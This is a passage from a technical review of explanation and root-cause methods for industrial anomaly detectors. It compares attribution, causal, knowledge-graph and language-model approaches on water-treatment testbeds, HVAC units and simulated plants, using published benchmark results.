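
Earlier results were more encouraging. Fung and colleagues cite Kravchik and Shabtai, who correctly located 8 of 10 attacks on SWaT by looking at one to four of the components with the largest errors. However, Kravchik and Shabtai did not evaluate the other 22 of SWaT's 32 attacks.

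### AvgRank

The last column of the table gives AvgRank, a measure that Fung and colleagues proposed so that they could combine results from plants of different sizes. It is

AvgRank = average of (manipulated component's place in the ranking / number of components)

Lower scores are better, and a random ranking would score about 0.5. The GRU scored 0.141, so the manipulated component was on average about 14% of the way down the list, or about seventh in a plant with 51 components.

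Two methods with the same average rank can differ in how useful they are to an operator. In a plant with 50 components, a method that always ranks the right one tenth has an AvgRank of 0.2. A method that ranks it first 80% of the time and 46th the rest of the time also scores 0.2, but would be far more useful to someone with time for only one check. A milder case occurred among the neural networks, where the CNN ranked the right component first most often but had the worst AvgRank of the three.

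### Attribution methods did no better at the alarm

Fung and colleagues also adapted eight attribution methods to the neural networks, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. To choose among them, they constructed artificial cases in which the network's prediction was exactly right, changed one input by two standard deviations, and checked how high each method ranked that input. Three methods did best:

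- SHAP.
- Saliency maps, which multiply each reading by the slope of the total error with respect to it.
- LEMNA, a relative of LIME designed for security software, which fits a mixture of linear formulas instead of a single one.

Integrated gradients did worse than the plain saliency map. The researchers used the average normal value of each component as the baseline, and they suggest that no single baseline can represent a plant's normal behaviour well. Their result is therefore only weak evidence against Sipple's version, which uses the nearest normal reading as its baseline.

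In the artificial cases, the saliency map and LEMNA always beat the ranking by prediction error, and SHAP usually did. When the researchers computed attributions at the alarm for the actual manipulations, prediction error did best for the CNN, the GRU and the LSTM. For the CNN, its AvgRank (lower is better) was 0.187, compared with 0.224 for SHAP, 0.246 for LEMNA and 0.257 for the saliency map.

Artificial tests are easier because changing one input leaves the others as they were. Sharma, Mirzan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Tree Explanation Methods for Anomaly Reasoning*, obtained high scores in such a test. They used a model that predicts how long database queries take. They altered one of three system settings, such as the amount of memory, and compared the attributions before and after. SHAP ranked the altered setting first in 61% of cases. TreeInterpreter, a faster method that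 follows an input's path through each decision tree, did so in 82%. Both methods ranked the altered setting in the top three in at least 86% of cases.

Sharma and colleagues also had an ideal baseline, the same query before the change. An operator lacks one because they can't observe the plant as it would have been without the fault.

### Why timing matters

The networks in the manipulation tests use the last 50 time steps as input, and the attribution methods use the same window to estimate how much each component contributed to an alarm. If an alarm comes five steps after a manipulation begins, about 45 of those 50 steps are normal, so the window contains little evidence of what changed. If it comes several hundred steps later, the whole window is abnormal, but other components have had time to react.

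An attack on a chemical sensor in SWaT shows how an alarm can come late. The attacker raised the sensor's reading to 16, which caused part of the plant to shut down. The sensor's own prediction error was too small to trigger the GRU detector. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, after the plant had responded and the total error had risen. By then, many components had drifted from their expected values.

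Fung and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a window that began when the manipulation did. The table shows AvgRank for the CNN. The middle column covers only alarms that came at least 50 steps after the start.

| Method | At the alarm | At the alarm, early alarms excluded | Window starts with the anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.187 | 0.121 | 0.164 |
| Saliency map | 0.257 | 0.209 | 0.164 |
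| SHAP | 0.224 | 0.168 | 0.167 |
| LEMNA | 0.246 | 0.101 | 0.112 |

With the better window, LEMNA's AvgRank fell from 0.246 to 0.112, making it the best of the four methods. In a plant with 51 components, this change would move the manipulated component from about 13th place to about sixth. LEMNA was also the best method for the GRU and the LSTM.

Operators can't simply use this window, because they know when the alarm went off but not when the anomaly began. The researchers knew the start time because the people who ran the attacks had recorded it. Alarms rarely come at the ideal moment. Of the CNN's 103 detections, 52 came within the first 50 steps, only 10 came between then and step 100, and 41 came after at least 100 steps.

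The middle column suggests that software could partly solve this problem by waiting for more abnormal data before explaining an alarm. Most of LEMNA's poor result came from early alarms, for which its AvgRank was 0.388, compared with 0.096 for alarms at least 100 steps after the start. However, the early and late alarms involved different manipulations, so timing may not explain all of the difference.

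Attributions may also be useful for anomalies that nobody noticed at the time. When the window started at the manipulation, LEMNA scored 0.106 on anomalies the CNN had missed, about the same as on those it had detected. Prediction error scored 0.334 on the missed anomalies, which makes sense because the errors had been too small to raise an alarm. Engineers could apply LEMNA to stored data after an incident if they knew roughly when to look from other evidence, such as a damaged batch.

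### Which manipulations are hardest to locate

The accuracy of explanations varies widely with the type of component. A continuous actuator can take any position in a range, while a categorical one has a few fixed states, such as open and closed. The next table gives AvgRank for the CNN, again with the window starting at the anomaly.

| Method | Sensors | Continuous actuators | Categorical actuators |
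|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.330 |
| Saliency map | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.281 |
| SHAP | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.275 |
| LEMNA | 0.085 | 0.034 | 0.291 |

Prediction error works much better for sensors than for actuators. The attribution methods are excellent on continuous actuators but poor on categorical ones, probably because they treat the code for "open" or "closed" as an ordinary number. Some of the difference between actuator types may instead come from differences between the plants. SWaT's valves and pumps are categorical, so most of the categorical cases came from a real water system, while the continuous ones probably came mainly from the simulator.

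Larger manipulations were easier to locate with every method. For the CNN, the correlation between AvgRank and the logarithm of the manipulation's size ranged from −0.34 to −0.54, so size accounted for roughly 11% to 30% of the variation in AvgRank. Fung and colleagues note that large manipulations tend to be obvious anyway, so operators have the least need for attributions in the cases where attributions are most accurate.

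Attacks on several components at once were also harder to explain. LEMNA's AvgRank for the CNN was 0.070 when an attack changed one component and 0.252 when it changed more than one.

Gradual changes were the hardest to explain. In the simulated plant, the researchers compared a sudden jump in a sensor's reading with a slow climb to the same value, using the five cases that all three networks detected in every form. For the CNN, the average delay before detection rose from 200 to 1,232 seconds, and LEMNA's AvgRank rose from 0.117 to 0.551, no better than a random order. The AvgRank for the ranking by prediction error rose much less, from 0.075 to 0.147. Five cases are few, but the result is relevant to maintenance because a sensor that slowly loses its calibration produces this kind of climb.

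### Combining methods

Since different methods suit different components, Fung and colleagues combined three of them. After putting the scores on a common scale, they added them up as follows:

- For a sensor: prediction error + saliency + LEMNA
- For an actuator: prediction error + β × (saliency + LEMNA)

A β above 1 gives the attribution methods more weight on actuators, where prediction error is weak. The combination had a lower AvgRank than any single method over most of the time steps tested, including when the researchers counted time from the alarm instead of the true start. The best result under these realistic conditions came from a β of 2.5 and an explanation computed 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm.

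For the LSTM on SWaT, the combination roughly halved how often the top-ten list left out the manipulated component, from about 40% of the time with prediction error to about 20%. However, the researchers chose β and the delay using the same manipulations they tested on, so the gain might be smaller at a new plant. In their survey, discussed later, seven professionals rated a list with about this error rate as slightly to moderately useful, depending on its length.

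### Technicians' labels and 53 repairs

Sipple and Youssef report much better results from real equipment. They used two measures, and it is worth looking at how each one works.

The first is attribution error. Expert technicians chose the readings that were relevant to a fault, and the researchers divided a total of 1 equally among them. With *D* readings, the error is

error = (1/D) × Σ |Bᵢ − βᵢ|

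where Bᵢ is the explanation's share for reading *i* and βᵢ is the share in the technicians' label (unrelated to the weight β above). The table shows the average errors, along with the error of an imaginary explanation that gives every reading a share of zero.

| Equipment | Integrated gradients | SHAP | LIME | All shares zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAV unit (12 readings) | 7.5% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 8.3% |
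| Aircraft engine (16 readings) | 6.0% | 7.4% | 12.8% | 6.25% |

Dividing by the number of readings makes every error look small, including the 7.5% error on the VAV unit. If the shares of blame add up to 1, that error means that about 45% of the blame was in a different place from the technicians' label, compared with 79% for SHAP. Integrated gradients did only slightly better than an explanation that assigns no blame, and SHAP and LIME did worse.

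The measure can also penalize a useful explanation too heavily. Suppose the technicians consider two of 12 readings relevant and the explanation gives all the blame to one of them. The error is (0.5 + 0.5)/12, or 8.3%, the same as for blaming nothing, even though the explanation would lead a technician to a relevant reading. LIME's error for the aircraft exceeds 12.5%, the largest possible with 16 readings if the shares are positive and add up to 1, so its shares presumably did not meet those conditions.

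Each dataset also covers only one fault. The VAV data consists of 406 anomalous readings from the unit with the intermittent temperature sensor. The aircraft data has 448, from a flight in which a fuel pump partly failed and the fuel pressure, normally 50 to 80 psi, rose to between 80 and 120. Integrated gradients therefore did best on two faults, which is much less evidence than 854 separate tests would provide.

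The second measure covers more faults. Sipple and Youssef collected 53 real VAV failures, and technicians recorded which part they had replaced or reconfigured in each. An explanation counted as a success if it identified at least one reading associated with the fault. For a failed damper, for example, it had to include either the airflow setpoint or the measured airflow. Of the 53 explanations, 51 (96%) succeeded.

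The success rule helps to explain why this figure is so much higher than the 24% to 39% for manipulated components. A fault in a VAV unit may have several associated readings, and an explanation succeeds if it includes any one of them, however many readings it lists. If two of the 12 readings are associated with the fault, an explanation that lists three at random will include at least one of the two 45% of the time, and one that lists five will do so 68% of the time. A single random guess among SWaT's 51 components would be right 2% of the time.

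An explanation that succeeds under this rule has pointed to the right part of the device, which can save a technician a lot of time, but it may not have identified the broken component. For the VAV unit with cool supply water, an explanation that attributed the anomaly to the working valve would presumably count as a success if the technicians associated the valve's position with the water supply.

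There are other reasons for the gap. All 53 examples were devices that needed repair, so the test included no false alarms. Timing may also have helped, since Fung and colleagues had to explain each manipulation at the first alarm. The two failures in the repair test were devices that technicians repaired well after the original fault. This fits the hot-water case, where the valve's share fell from 74% to about 43% within half an hour as the airflow changed to compensate.

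### Newer benchmarks

Results from 2025 and 2026 have not closed the gap. In *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails*, Muhammad, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested nine existing root-cause analysis methods and a new one based on a language model. These methods rank components directly from their readings instead of explaining a detector's score, so the results are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but they show how hard the task remains on the same kind of data.

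The physical data covered 14 attacks on WADI, 36 on SWaT, and 48 days of faults in a heating and cooling unit. Those faults were a biased temperature sensor, a stuck outdoor-air damper, and a wrong setpoint for the economizer, which controls the use of outdoor air for cooling. For comparison, the researchers included three sets of faults in microservices, the small programs that together run an online service.

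| Data | Right cause first, best existing method | Right cause first, best of all methods | Right cause in top 15 by size of deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WADI | 21% | 33% | 64% |
| SWaT | 19% | 21% | 53% |
| Heating and cooling | 15% | 28% | 35% |
| Microservices | 56–86% | 69–94% | 98–100% |

Microservice faults are much easier to locate because a fault such as an overloaded processor pushes the faulty service's own measurements far above normal. In 43 of the 53 cases involving physical components where the true cause was missing from the top 15, its signal had instead dropped, switched state or stayed the same.

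Some of these misses occur because the deviation measure counts only rises. But BARO, an existing method that also counts drops, never ranked the right component first for the heating and cooling faults and ranked it in the top five only 6% of the time. The normal day used for comparison had different weather, which may have made healthy sensors look abnormal.

In other respects, the test conditions favored the methods. For the water systems, every method received the true start time of the attack. When the researchers shifted that time by five minutes, the share of SWaT causes that appeared in the list of 15 candidates fell by 17 to 22 percentage points. If an attack had several causes, finding any one of them counted as a success, much like the rule for the 53 repairs.

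Small choices in the software, such as how it breaks ties, can also distort a benchmark. When Muhammad and colleagues added the sensors that became abnormal earliest to the list of 15, the share of lists containing the true cause rose from 35% to 65% for the heating and cooling faults. But most of those sensors had crossed the threshold at the same moment, and the software listed ties alphabetically. When the researchers broke ties by the size of the deviation instead, the share was 31%, so the apparent improvement had come from the alphabetical order.

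Results for one method can differ greatly between tests. On SWaT, KernelSHAP did no better than chance in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*. SHAP did clearly better than chance in the tests by Fung and colleagues. Those tests used different detectors, included two other plants, and scored one moment per manipulation instead of averaging over all anomalous windows. A method's success rate at one plant is therefore a poor guide to its success rate at another.

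Most of these benchmarks also measure success only after a correct alarm. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) uses AvgRank to compare a new method with LIME, SHAP and LEMNA on SWaT and WADI. Both of its detectors caught only 8 of SWaT's 13 attacks on several components. The paper excludes false alarms from the scoring, which is a sensible way to isolate the attribution method, but an operator will receive explanations for false alarms too.

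### Faithfulness tests

Faithfulness tests need no record of the true cause, but their results depend on how the researchers alter the readings. *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, published in January 2026, tests explanations for autoencoders that listen to an industrial wood planer. The test replaces the moments that an explanation highlights with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, runs the detector again, and calculates

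faithfulness = 1 − (new reconstruction error / original reconstruction error)

with negative values counted as zero. If the error falls from 10 to 4, the score is 0.6.

The most faithful explanation was a simple map of the reconstruction error. This is unsurprising, because the map and the test use much the same definition of importance. The map highlights the places where the recording differs most from its reconstruction, and the test replaces those places with the reconstruction.

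The researchers also compared a standard autoencoder with a masked one, which was trained to fill in hidden patches of the sound, with 30% hidden at a time. Explanations of the masked autoencoder were more faithful with all six methods, even though it was slightly worse at detecting anomalies. Over five training runs, its AUC averaged 0.864, against 0.885 for the standard version.

To check whether the explanations were correct, experts marked the anomalous moments in 46 recordings of broken, stuck or uneven boards. Against these marks, the best explanation for the masked autoencoder had an F-score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.63, compared with 0.55 for the standard autoencoder. The 0.63 came from a saliency map, although the error map was more faithful. The experts had excluded recordings in which the anomaly was unclear, and their marks show when something went wrong but not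 which part of the machine was responsible.

One version of the faithfulness test replaces a segment only if it overlaps with the experts' marks, so its score combines faithfulness with correctness. If the detector had reacted to a background noise outside the marked period, an explanation that highlighted the noise would be faithful but would get no credit in this version.

Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Explainable Anomaly Detection for Monitoring of Cold Rolling Process*, used a different test on a simulated steel mill with 42 variables. They replaced 20 randomly chosen variables with baseline values, recorded how much the anomaly score changed, and repeated this 100 times for each anomaly. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between these changes and the total attribution of the replaced variables, so it is high if replacing the variables with large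 attributions changes the anomaly score most.

SHAP was the most faithful method for all eight detectors tested. LIME did reasonably well on detectors built from trees but poorly on autoencoders, and counterfactuals generally came last. The test favours SHAP, which replaces groups of variables in much the same way as the test does. LIME could describe the detector accurately near the flagged reading and still score badly when the test changes 20 variables at once.

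Jakubowski and colleagues also measured how evenly each explanation divided the blame among the 42 variables. Their scale runs from 0, when one variable gets all the blame, to about 3.73, when all 42 get equal shares. Most explanations were closer to the upper end, so an operator would have had many variables to check. SHAP's explanations of motor failures for the autoencoders were more concentrated, which fits the fault, since it affected only one variable. But an explanation that put all the blame on the wrong variable would also have scored 0. The simulation recorded which kind of fault it had introduced, but the researchers did not score the explanations against that record.

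## Why can a faithful explanation still miss the root cause?

An attribution can describe a detector's score accurately and still leave out the broken part, because it lists only sensor readings and the fault may lie elsewhere. The VAV unit that lost its hot water shows how this happens. Sipple and Youssef recorded the attribution as the fault spread:

- **11:40.** The supply water cools and the anomaly score starts to climb. The heating valve opens further than usual to compensate.
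- **11:54.** The valve is 100% open, compared with an expected 50%, and gets about 74% of the blame.
- **12:00.** The room starts to cool, and the airflow begins to change as well.
- **12:24.** The airflow reads 1.2, compared with an expected 0.5. The valve now gets 43% of the blame and the airflow 41%.

The valve and the airflow were both responding to the fault, not causing it. The attribution became less helpful over time because the control loop kept moving working parts into abnormal positions. It could never have identified the water supply, because the unit had no reading for the water's temperature.

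Sipple and Youssef conclude that diagnoses will be ambiguous when a device has too few independent measurements, and that technicians should look at the earliest abnormal readings, before the device has had time to react. The VAV detector scores one reading at a time, so it avoids the timing problem that Fung and colleagues found with long windows.

Adding a water sensor would have helped, but the valve would still have been a possible cause alongside the cold water. The software can tell them apart only if it's given the fact that cold water makes the valve open, not the other way round.

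### Is the reading surprising, given its causes?

Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019), in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, describe a method that uses this kind of knowledge. It has four steps:

1. Draw a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The arrows must not form a loop.
2. Use normal data to fit a formula that predicts each variable from its direct causes. The prediction error is the variable's own disturbance, meaning everything that affects it apart from those causes.
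3. Give each variable in the anomalous reading a conditional outlier score, which measures how surprising its value is given its direct causes.
4. Pick the variable whose abnormal value needs explaining, and use Shapley values to divide its outlier score among the disturbances of all the variables that lead to it.

A simple version of the conditional score is

|x − value predicted from its direct causes| / usual size of the disturbance

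A variable with no causes in the graph is compared with its own average instead.

Janzing and colleagues tried the score on a measuring station in England, just below the point where three rivers meet. On 16 March 2019, the flow there was 9.58 standard deviations from its average. But given the flows measured upstream on the three rivers, its conditional score was only 2.39, just under their threshold of 2.5. The reading was extreme because a lot of water was arriving, so nobody needed to look for a cause at the station itself.

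They also tested the score on 190 simulated systems of 18 variables each, where they knew which variables they had disturbed. The conditional score identified the disturbed variables better than the ordinary score at every strength of disturbance. The test favoured the method, because each simulated fault was an unusually large disturbance added to a variable, which is exactly the kind of fault the method looks for.

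### A chain of three temperatures

Suppose a simple heater has no thermostat, so nothing compensates for a fault. Hot water warms the air, and the air warms the room. Let *w*, *a* and *r* be the number of degrees by which the water, the air and the room are colder than normal. In normal operation,

w = water's own disturbance (standard deviation 1)

a = w + air's own disturbance (standard deviation 0.5)

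r = a + room's own disturbance (standard deviation 0.5)

One day the boiler partly fails, and the readings are w = 3, a = 3.5 and r = 4. The air and the room have each lost an extra half degree for ordinary reasons, such as a draught.

A detector that uses the squared Mahalanobis distance gives this reading a score of

f = w² + 4(a − w)² + 4(r − a)² = 9 + 1 + 1 = 11

which is above 7.8, the level that 5% of normal readings exceed. Starting from an average reading, Shapley values and integrated gradients both divide the 11 points into 3 for the water, 0 for the air and 8 for the room. The division is exact, and it puts most of the blame at the wrong end of the chain. The water gets so little because a colder water reading would have matched the cold air better, which partly cancels the effect of its own strangeness.

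The causal method starts from the conditional scores. The water is 3 standard deviations from normal and has no cause in the graph, so its score is 3. The air is half a degree colder than expected given the water, which is one standard deviation of its disturbance, so its score is 1. The room's score is also 1.

The last step is to explain the room's temperature. The probability that a room is at least 4 degrees too cold is about 1 in 1,800, and the outlier score is the negative logarithm of that probability, 7.5. If the software fixes the water's disturbance at its actual value and lets the other two vary normally, the probability rises to about 1 in 13. Fixing only the air's disturbance raises it to about 1 in 1,100. The Shapley values are averages of such changes, measured in the logarithm of the probability.

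| | Water | Air | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees below normal | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Standard deviations from its own average | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Conditional outlier score | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary attribution of the detector's score | 27% | 0% | 73% |
| Causal attribution of the room's score | 74% | 13% | 13% |

Ranking the sensors by their distance from average would also have put the room sensor first, but a technician who followed the causal attribution would start by checking the water.

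Causal analysis can trace a fault back only to the first sensor the fault affected. Without a water temperature sensor, air temperature would have no cause in the graph. Its conditional score would rise from 1.0 to 3.1, and the method would wrongly identify the air heater as the root cause.

### When the graph is wrong or incomplete

The result also depends on the direction of the arrows. If someone drew the chain backwards, from the room to the air to the water, the conditional scores would become 3.3 for the room and 0.4 for each of the others, so the method would identify the room as the root cause. Normal data would not reveal the mistake, because both graphs fit equally well when the relationships are linear and the disturbances are bell-shaped. An engineer would notice it at once, because a cold room does not cool the boiler in this system.

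The method also assumes that no hidden cause affects several variables at once. In Janzing and colleagues' river data, all four stations had high conditional scores on 13 March 2019. Their graph didn't include rainfall, so the method treated the scores as four separate anomalies. They suggested heavy rain as the explanation only after looking outside the data.

Control loops are another difficulty. In a VAV unit, the room temperature affects the valve, the valve affects the air, and the air affects the room temperature again. One solution is to treat each sensor at each time step as a separate variable, so that the causal arrows run only forwards in time. The causal graph then grows quickly, since a unit with 12 readings would need 72 variables to cover the current time step and five earlier ones.

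Yokoyama, Shingaki and colleagues (2024), in *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis and its application in time-series prediction error diagnosis*, use this solution and also learn the graph from data. Their method explains unusually large forecast errors and treats the error as another variable in the graph. In a simulation, they disturbed a variable, X1, that affected the forecast's target only through another variable, X2. The causal method identified X1, but LIME, a version of integrated gradients, likelihood compensation and two other methods almost never did in 50 trials. Most of them instead identified X2, the most useful variable for predicting the target.

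Yokoyama and colleagues then tested what happens when the graph is wrong by adding one, two or three false arrows to a small graph. The number of false arrows made almost no difference. The size of the fault mattered much more, with accuracy of about 66% when the added disturbance was as large as the average normal one and 99% when it was nearly twice as large. These results offer limited reassurance because fitting the formula can reduce the effect of a superfluous arrow, but cannot make up for an arrow that is missing or points the wrong way. They did not test those errors or include the correct graph in the comparison.

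The field test examined the five largest errors in a forecast of water flow into a dam in Hokkaido. The method's top two variables came from measuring points upstream of the dam, which makes geographical sense. But ranking the variables by their distance from average gave the same top two, so the case does not show that the causal analysis improved on this simpler method.

In 2026, Suhr and colleagues tested their method with true and learned causal graphs, using data from the Causal Chambers, physical devices built so that researchers know what affects what. With the true graph, the method found 90% of the root causes of medium-sized disturbances. It did worse with a graph learned from the data, and the learned graphs differed substantially from the true one even when the data contained no anomalies. For large disturbances, ordinary Shapley values on an autoencoder did about as well as the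 method with the true graph and better than the method with the learned one.

They suggest this may be because no chain in the graph was more than two arrows long, so a disturbance could not spread far from its source. Ordinary attribution may be good enough for such a device. A plant with long chains has more to gain from causal analysis, but its graph is harder to learn.

*Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) replaces the Shapley calculation with integrated gradients over the disturbances, which avoids scoring every group of variables. The method works for nonlinear relationships and for disturbances whose usual size changes with conditions. The paper reports better accuracy and speed than earlier methods on simulated systems and on data from cloud services and supply chains. The user must still supply the causal graph,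 and the method still assumes there are no hidden common causes.

### A faulty measurement or a changed mechanism

An explanation can identify the right variable without showing what went wrong there. Suhr and colleagues distinguish a measurement anomaly, in which the process is normal but a value is recorded wrongly, from a mechanistic anomaly, in which the process itself has changed. Their model gives every variable a true value and a recorded value. A measurement anomaly changes only the recorded value and leaves other variables unaffected, while a mechanistic anomaly changes the true value and therefore also affects the variables that depend on it.

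In the three-temperature chain, suppose the water is normal but the air reads 3.5 degrees too cold. There are two possibilities:

- The room is normal. The air reading now disagrees with both the water and the room, each time by seven times the usual disturbance. One bad thermometer would explain both disagreements. Otherwise the heater must have failed just as something else warmed the room by the missing amount.
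- The room is also 3.5 degrees too cold. The room agrees with the air, so the air really is cold, and the fault probably lies between the water and the air.

The method compares the probabilities of such explanations. It treats failures as rare, so it ranks one failure as more probable than two unless the data strongly favour two.

The two causes need different repairs. A bad thermometer needs recalibrating or replacing, and until then the software can estimate the missing temperature from the other two. If the air really is cold, the heater needs repair, and overwriting the reading with an estimate would hide the fault.

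Suhr and colleagues also ran their method on 5,000 New York taxi trips. One trip had a recorded distance of 9.4 miles, but it lasted 12 seconds, cost $2.50 and ended almost exactly where it began. The method classified it as a measurement error, which makes sense because the distance implied a speed of more than three times the speed of sound. It classified two other trips as changes of mechanism because their fares, the $52 flat rate for Kennedy Airport, did not depend on distance or time. That classification was correct even though nothing was wrong with the trips, so a changed mechanism is not always a fault.

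The two types of anomaly are impossible to tell apart at the end of a chain. If only the room thermometer reads cold, either the room is cold or the thermometer is wrong, and no amount of data from these three sensors can show which. The two-sensor heating unit with the stuck temperature sensor had the same problem, because no other reading depended on the air temperature.

The model also assumes that recorded values do not affect the process. This is a serious restriction for controlled equipment, where a thermostat's reading determines how far a valve opens. In Sipple and Youssef's other VAV unit, the intermittent temperature sensor's measurement error may have affected the process in this way, with effects that spread like those of a changed mechanism.

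### Look-up tables and knowledge graphs

Engineers often know how a plant fits together, so the software does not always have to learn it from data. *Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection and Explained Fault Localization in Industrial Cooling Systems* (Holly, Heel and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple use of this knowledge in a refrigeration system with 34 sensors, of the kind that food wholesalers use. An autoencoder raised the alarm and ranked the sensors by reconstruction error. A look-up table, written by three experts with several years of maintenance experience, then matched each sensor with a component and a type of failure.

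The table makes a long list of sensors easier to act on. In one anomaly, ten signals had unusually large errors, and the largest accounted for only 32% of the total. In the table, six of the ten belong to the same component, and together they accounted for about 75%. In another anomaly, the same component accounted for about 58%.

Holly and colleagues describe these results as consistent, but they did not compare the named components with repair records. They tested only anomaly detection, against labels they had generated from experts' thresholds, and the best F1 score was 0.56. The autoencoder did detect the main anomaly, which also appeared in the labels and the plant's log files.

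A table can include parts that have no sensors, which an attribution cannot. For the VAV unit, an expert could write "check the hot-water supply" beside the valve position. But the same advice would appear if the valve were stuck open. Someone also has to write the table by hand for each type of component, even though the rest of the system is automatic.

A knowledge graph can hold more detail. It stores facts as links between named things, such as a sensor, the motor it is mounted on, and the ways that motor can fail. Klein, Malburg and Bergmann (2025), in *Combining informed data-driven anomaly detection with knowledge graphs for root cause analysis*, built one for a model factory with 61 data streams. In one example, the links lead from a vibration sensor to a conveyor motor, then to a loss of power, and finally to a worn bearing as the possible cause.

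In their system, a neural network first detects an anomaly by its distance from normal examples. The software then replaces one data stream at a time with the same stream from the nearest normal example, and marks a stream as suspicious if the replacement makes the reading look more normal. Finally, it looks up the suspicious streams in the knowledge graph and lists the faults or components linked to them. Engineers can add conditions, such as requiring that a motor be running before the software suggests a fault that shows only in a running motor.

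The best version found the correct fault or component for 60% of the anomalies it detected. When it was correct, it listed an average of 4.1 possible faults or 2.3 possible components. These lists are short enough to be useful, particularly since the top-ranked data stream was relevant for only 25% of the correctly detected anomalies.

The task was easier in the test than it would be in a working factory. The researchers stopped each search when it reached the correct answer, whereas a technician would have to check the suggestions to know which was correct. The researchers had also entered the faults that occurred in the test into the knowledge graph, but a factory's engineers can enter only the faults they have thought of.

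Klein and colleagues also tested a damaged knowledge graph, since real ones are rarely complete. Exact searches work less well when links are missing, so they also tried methods that represent each item as a list of numbers and guess missing links from similarities between the lists. These methods halved the number of wrong suggestions on the damaged graph, but exact searches worked best on the complete one.

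### Diagnosing the links between sensors

Sometimes every sensor works but the relationship between two of them has changed. A leaking duct, for instance, weakens the heater's effect on the room. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) extends causal analysis to such cases by adding a separate disturbance to each arrow in the causal graph. The method uses a batch of abnormal readings to estimate how far each arrow's strength has moved from normal, then divides the blame among the variables and arrows. Like the other causal methods, it starts from a known graph.

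XS2C, a system from August 2026, looks for the cause of a fault only in the links between sensors, meaning the influence of one sensor on another. *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (Ozgunay, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues, 2026) describes how it treats abnormal readings as symptoms and searches for the disrupted links that could have produced them. The software learns a graph of these directed links from normal data by checking whether one sensor's past readings help predict another's future readings. A graph neural network, which passes information along the links, then forecasts the readings of every sensor. The sensors whose forecasts fail most often during the fault count as symptoms.

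The software follows the arrows backwards from each abnormal sensor until it reaches a normal one. At least one influence along that path must be disrupted. In the three-temperature chain, suppose the air and room temperatures are abnormal but the water temperature is normal. The room temperature could be abnormal because the water's influence on the air is disrupted, or because the air's influence on the room is. Only the first would explain the abnormal air temperature. The simplest diagnosis is therefore a disrupted influence of the water on the air, which explains both abnormal readings. If the water temperature is abnormal too, the search fails because there is no normal sensor at which to stop.

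Larger graphs usually allow several diagnoses. To rank them, the software retrains part of the network on data from the fault and measures how much the weight of each influence changes. The fault must last long enough to provide training data, so the ranking is not available when the alarm first sounds. XS2C also assumes that all sensors are working, so it would look for a disrupted influence even if the real problem were a bad thermometer. The researchers hope to remove this limitation.

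Their tests used 20 faults in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant, and the attacks on the SWaT water-treatment testbed. The detector's average F1 score on the chemical plant was 0.70, compared with 0.62 for the best of three other graph-based detectors. Three of the faults were so faint that no detector scored above 0.18, which leaves little evidence for a diagnosis.

Ozgunay and colleagues report the diagnoses as three case studies and give no overall success rate. The clearest result was for a sticking valve in the cooling system of the plant's reactor. The abnormal readings were the reactor's temperature and the flow and temperature of its cooling water. The valve controls the influence of the cooling-water flow on the reactor temperature, and XS2C ranked that influence first, with a change in weight of 0.34, more than twice the next candidate's.

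The diagnosis in the SWaT case was less precise. An attacker had kept a valve closed for 12 minutes, which disrupted the cleaning of a filter. All three top diagnoses included the link between a pump and a pressure sensor in the same stage of the plant as the valve, along with links further downstream. None included the valve itself. A technician who followed the diagnosis would have gone to the right stage but would still have had to find the valve.

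## Can a language model explain the alarm?

A language model can explain an alarm in two ways. It can take an attribution from other software and turn the numbers into prose, which is easier to read but adds no evidence about the equipment. It can also work as an agent that queries logs, measurements and manuals, chooses what to look up next, and writes a report on the probable root cause. An agent can find evidence the detector never had, such as the temperature of the hot water supplying a VAV unit, but it may misread that evidence.

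### Turning an attribution into prose

*LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026) argues that SHAP and LIME produce scores and plots for developers and data scientists, which must then be turned into practical guidance. For the VAV unit that lost its hot water, a language model could write that the heating valve is fully open, that 50% would be normal, and that the valve accounts for most of the anomaly score. If it had the unit's manual, it could add that a working valve opens when the supply water is cool.

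A language model can misstate the attribution it is explaining. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested models on SHAP values from credit and hiring decisions. Every model stated at least 90% of the input values correctly, but mistakes about direction, meaning whether a value counted for or against the person, were more common. In 86% of those mistakes, the model presented something that had counted in a person's favour as a reason for rejecting them. Some of the errors came from the model's prior associations. In one credit dataset, having no checking account helped the applicant, but it sounds like a drawback and models described it as one. In the hiring data, gpt-4o-mini wrote that employees with outside job offers had received few offers.

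A language model could make a similar mistake with the two-sensor heating unit. At the reading (2, 1), the air temperature has a Shapley value of −1.7 because the warm air partly explains the open valve. A language model that treats every unusual reading as a symptom might list the warm air as a second reason for the alarm.

Software can catch many of these errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses a second model to extract each input's rank, direction and value from the prose, then compares them with the SHAP table. If everything matches, it reports that the text is "100% faithful to the SHAP table". But the table may point to the wrong part. A description of the VAV alarm that attributed 74% of the alarm to the heating valve would pass this check even though the valve was working.

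A language model's explanation can also hide uncertainty that is missing from the attribution scores. Idé and Abe found that Shapley values can vary widely with the choice of background data. A table of values from a single run doesn't show this variation, so a model given only that table could write a confident sentence about the input.

### Agents that look for the cause

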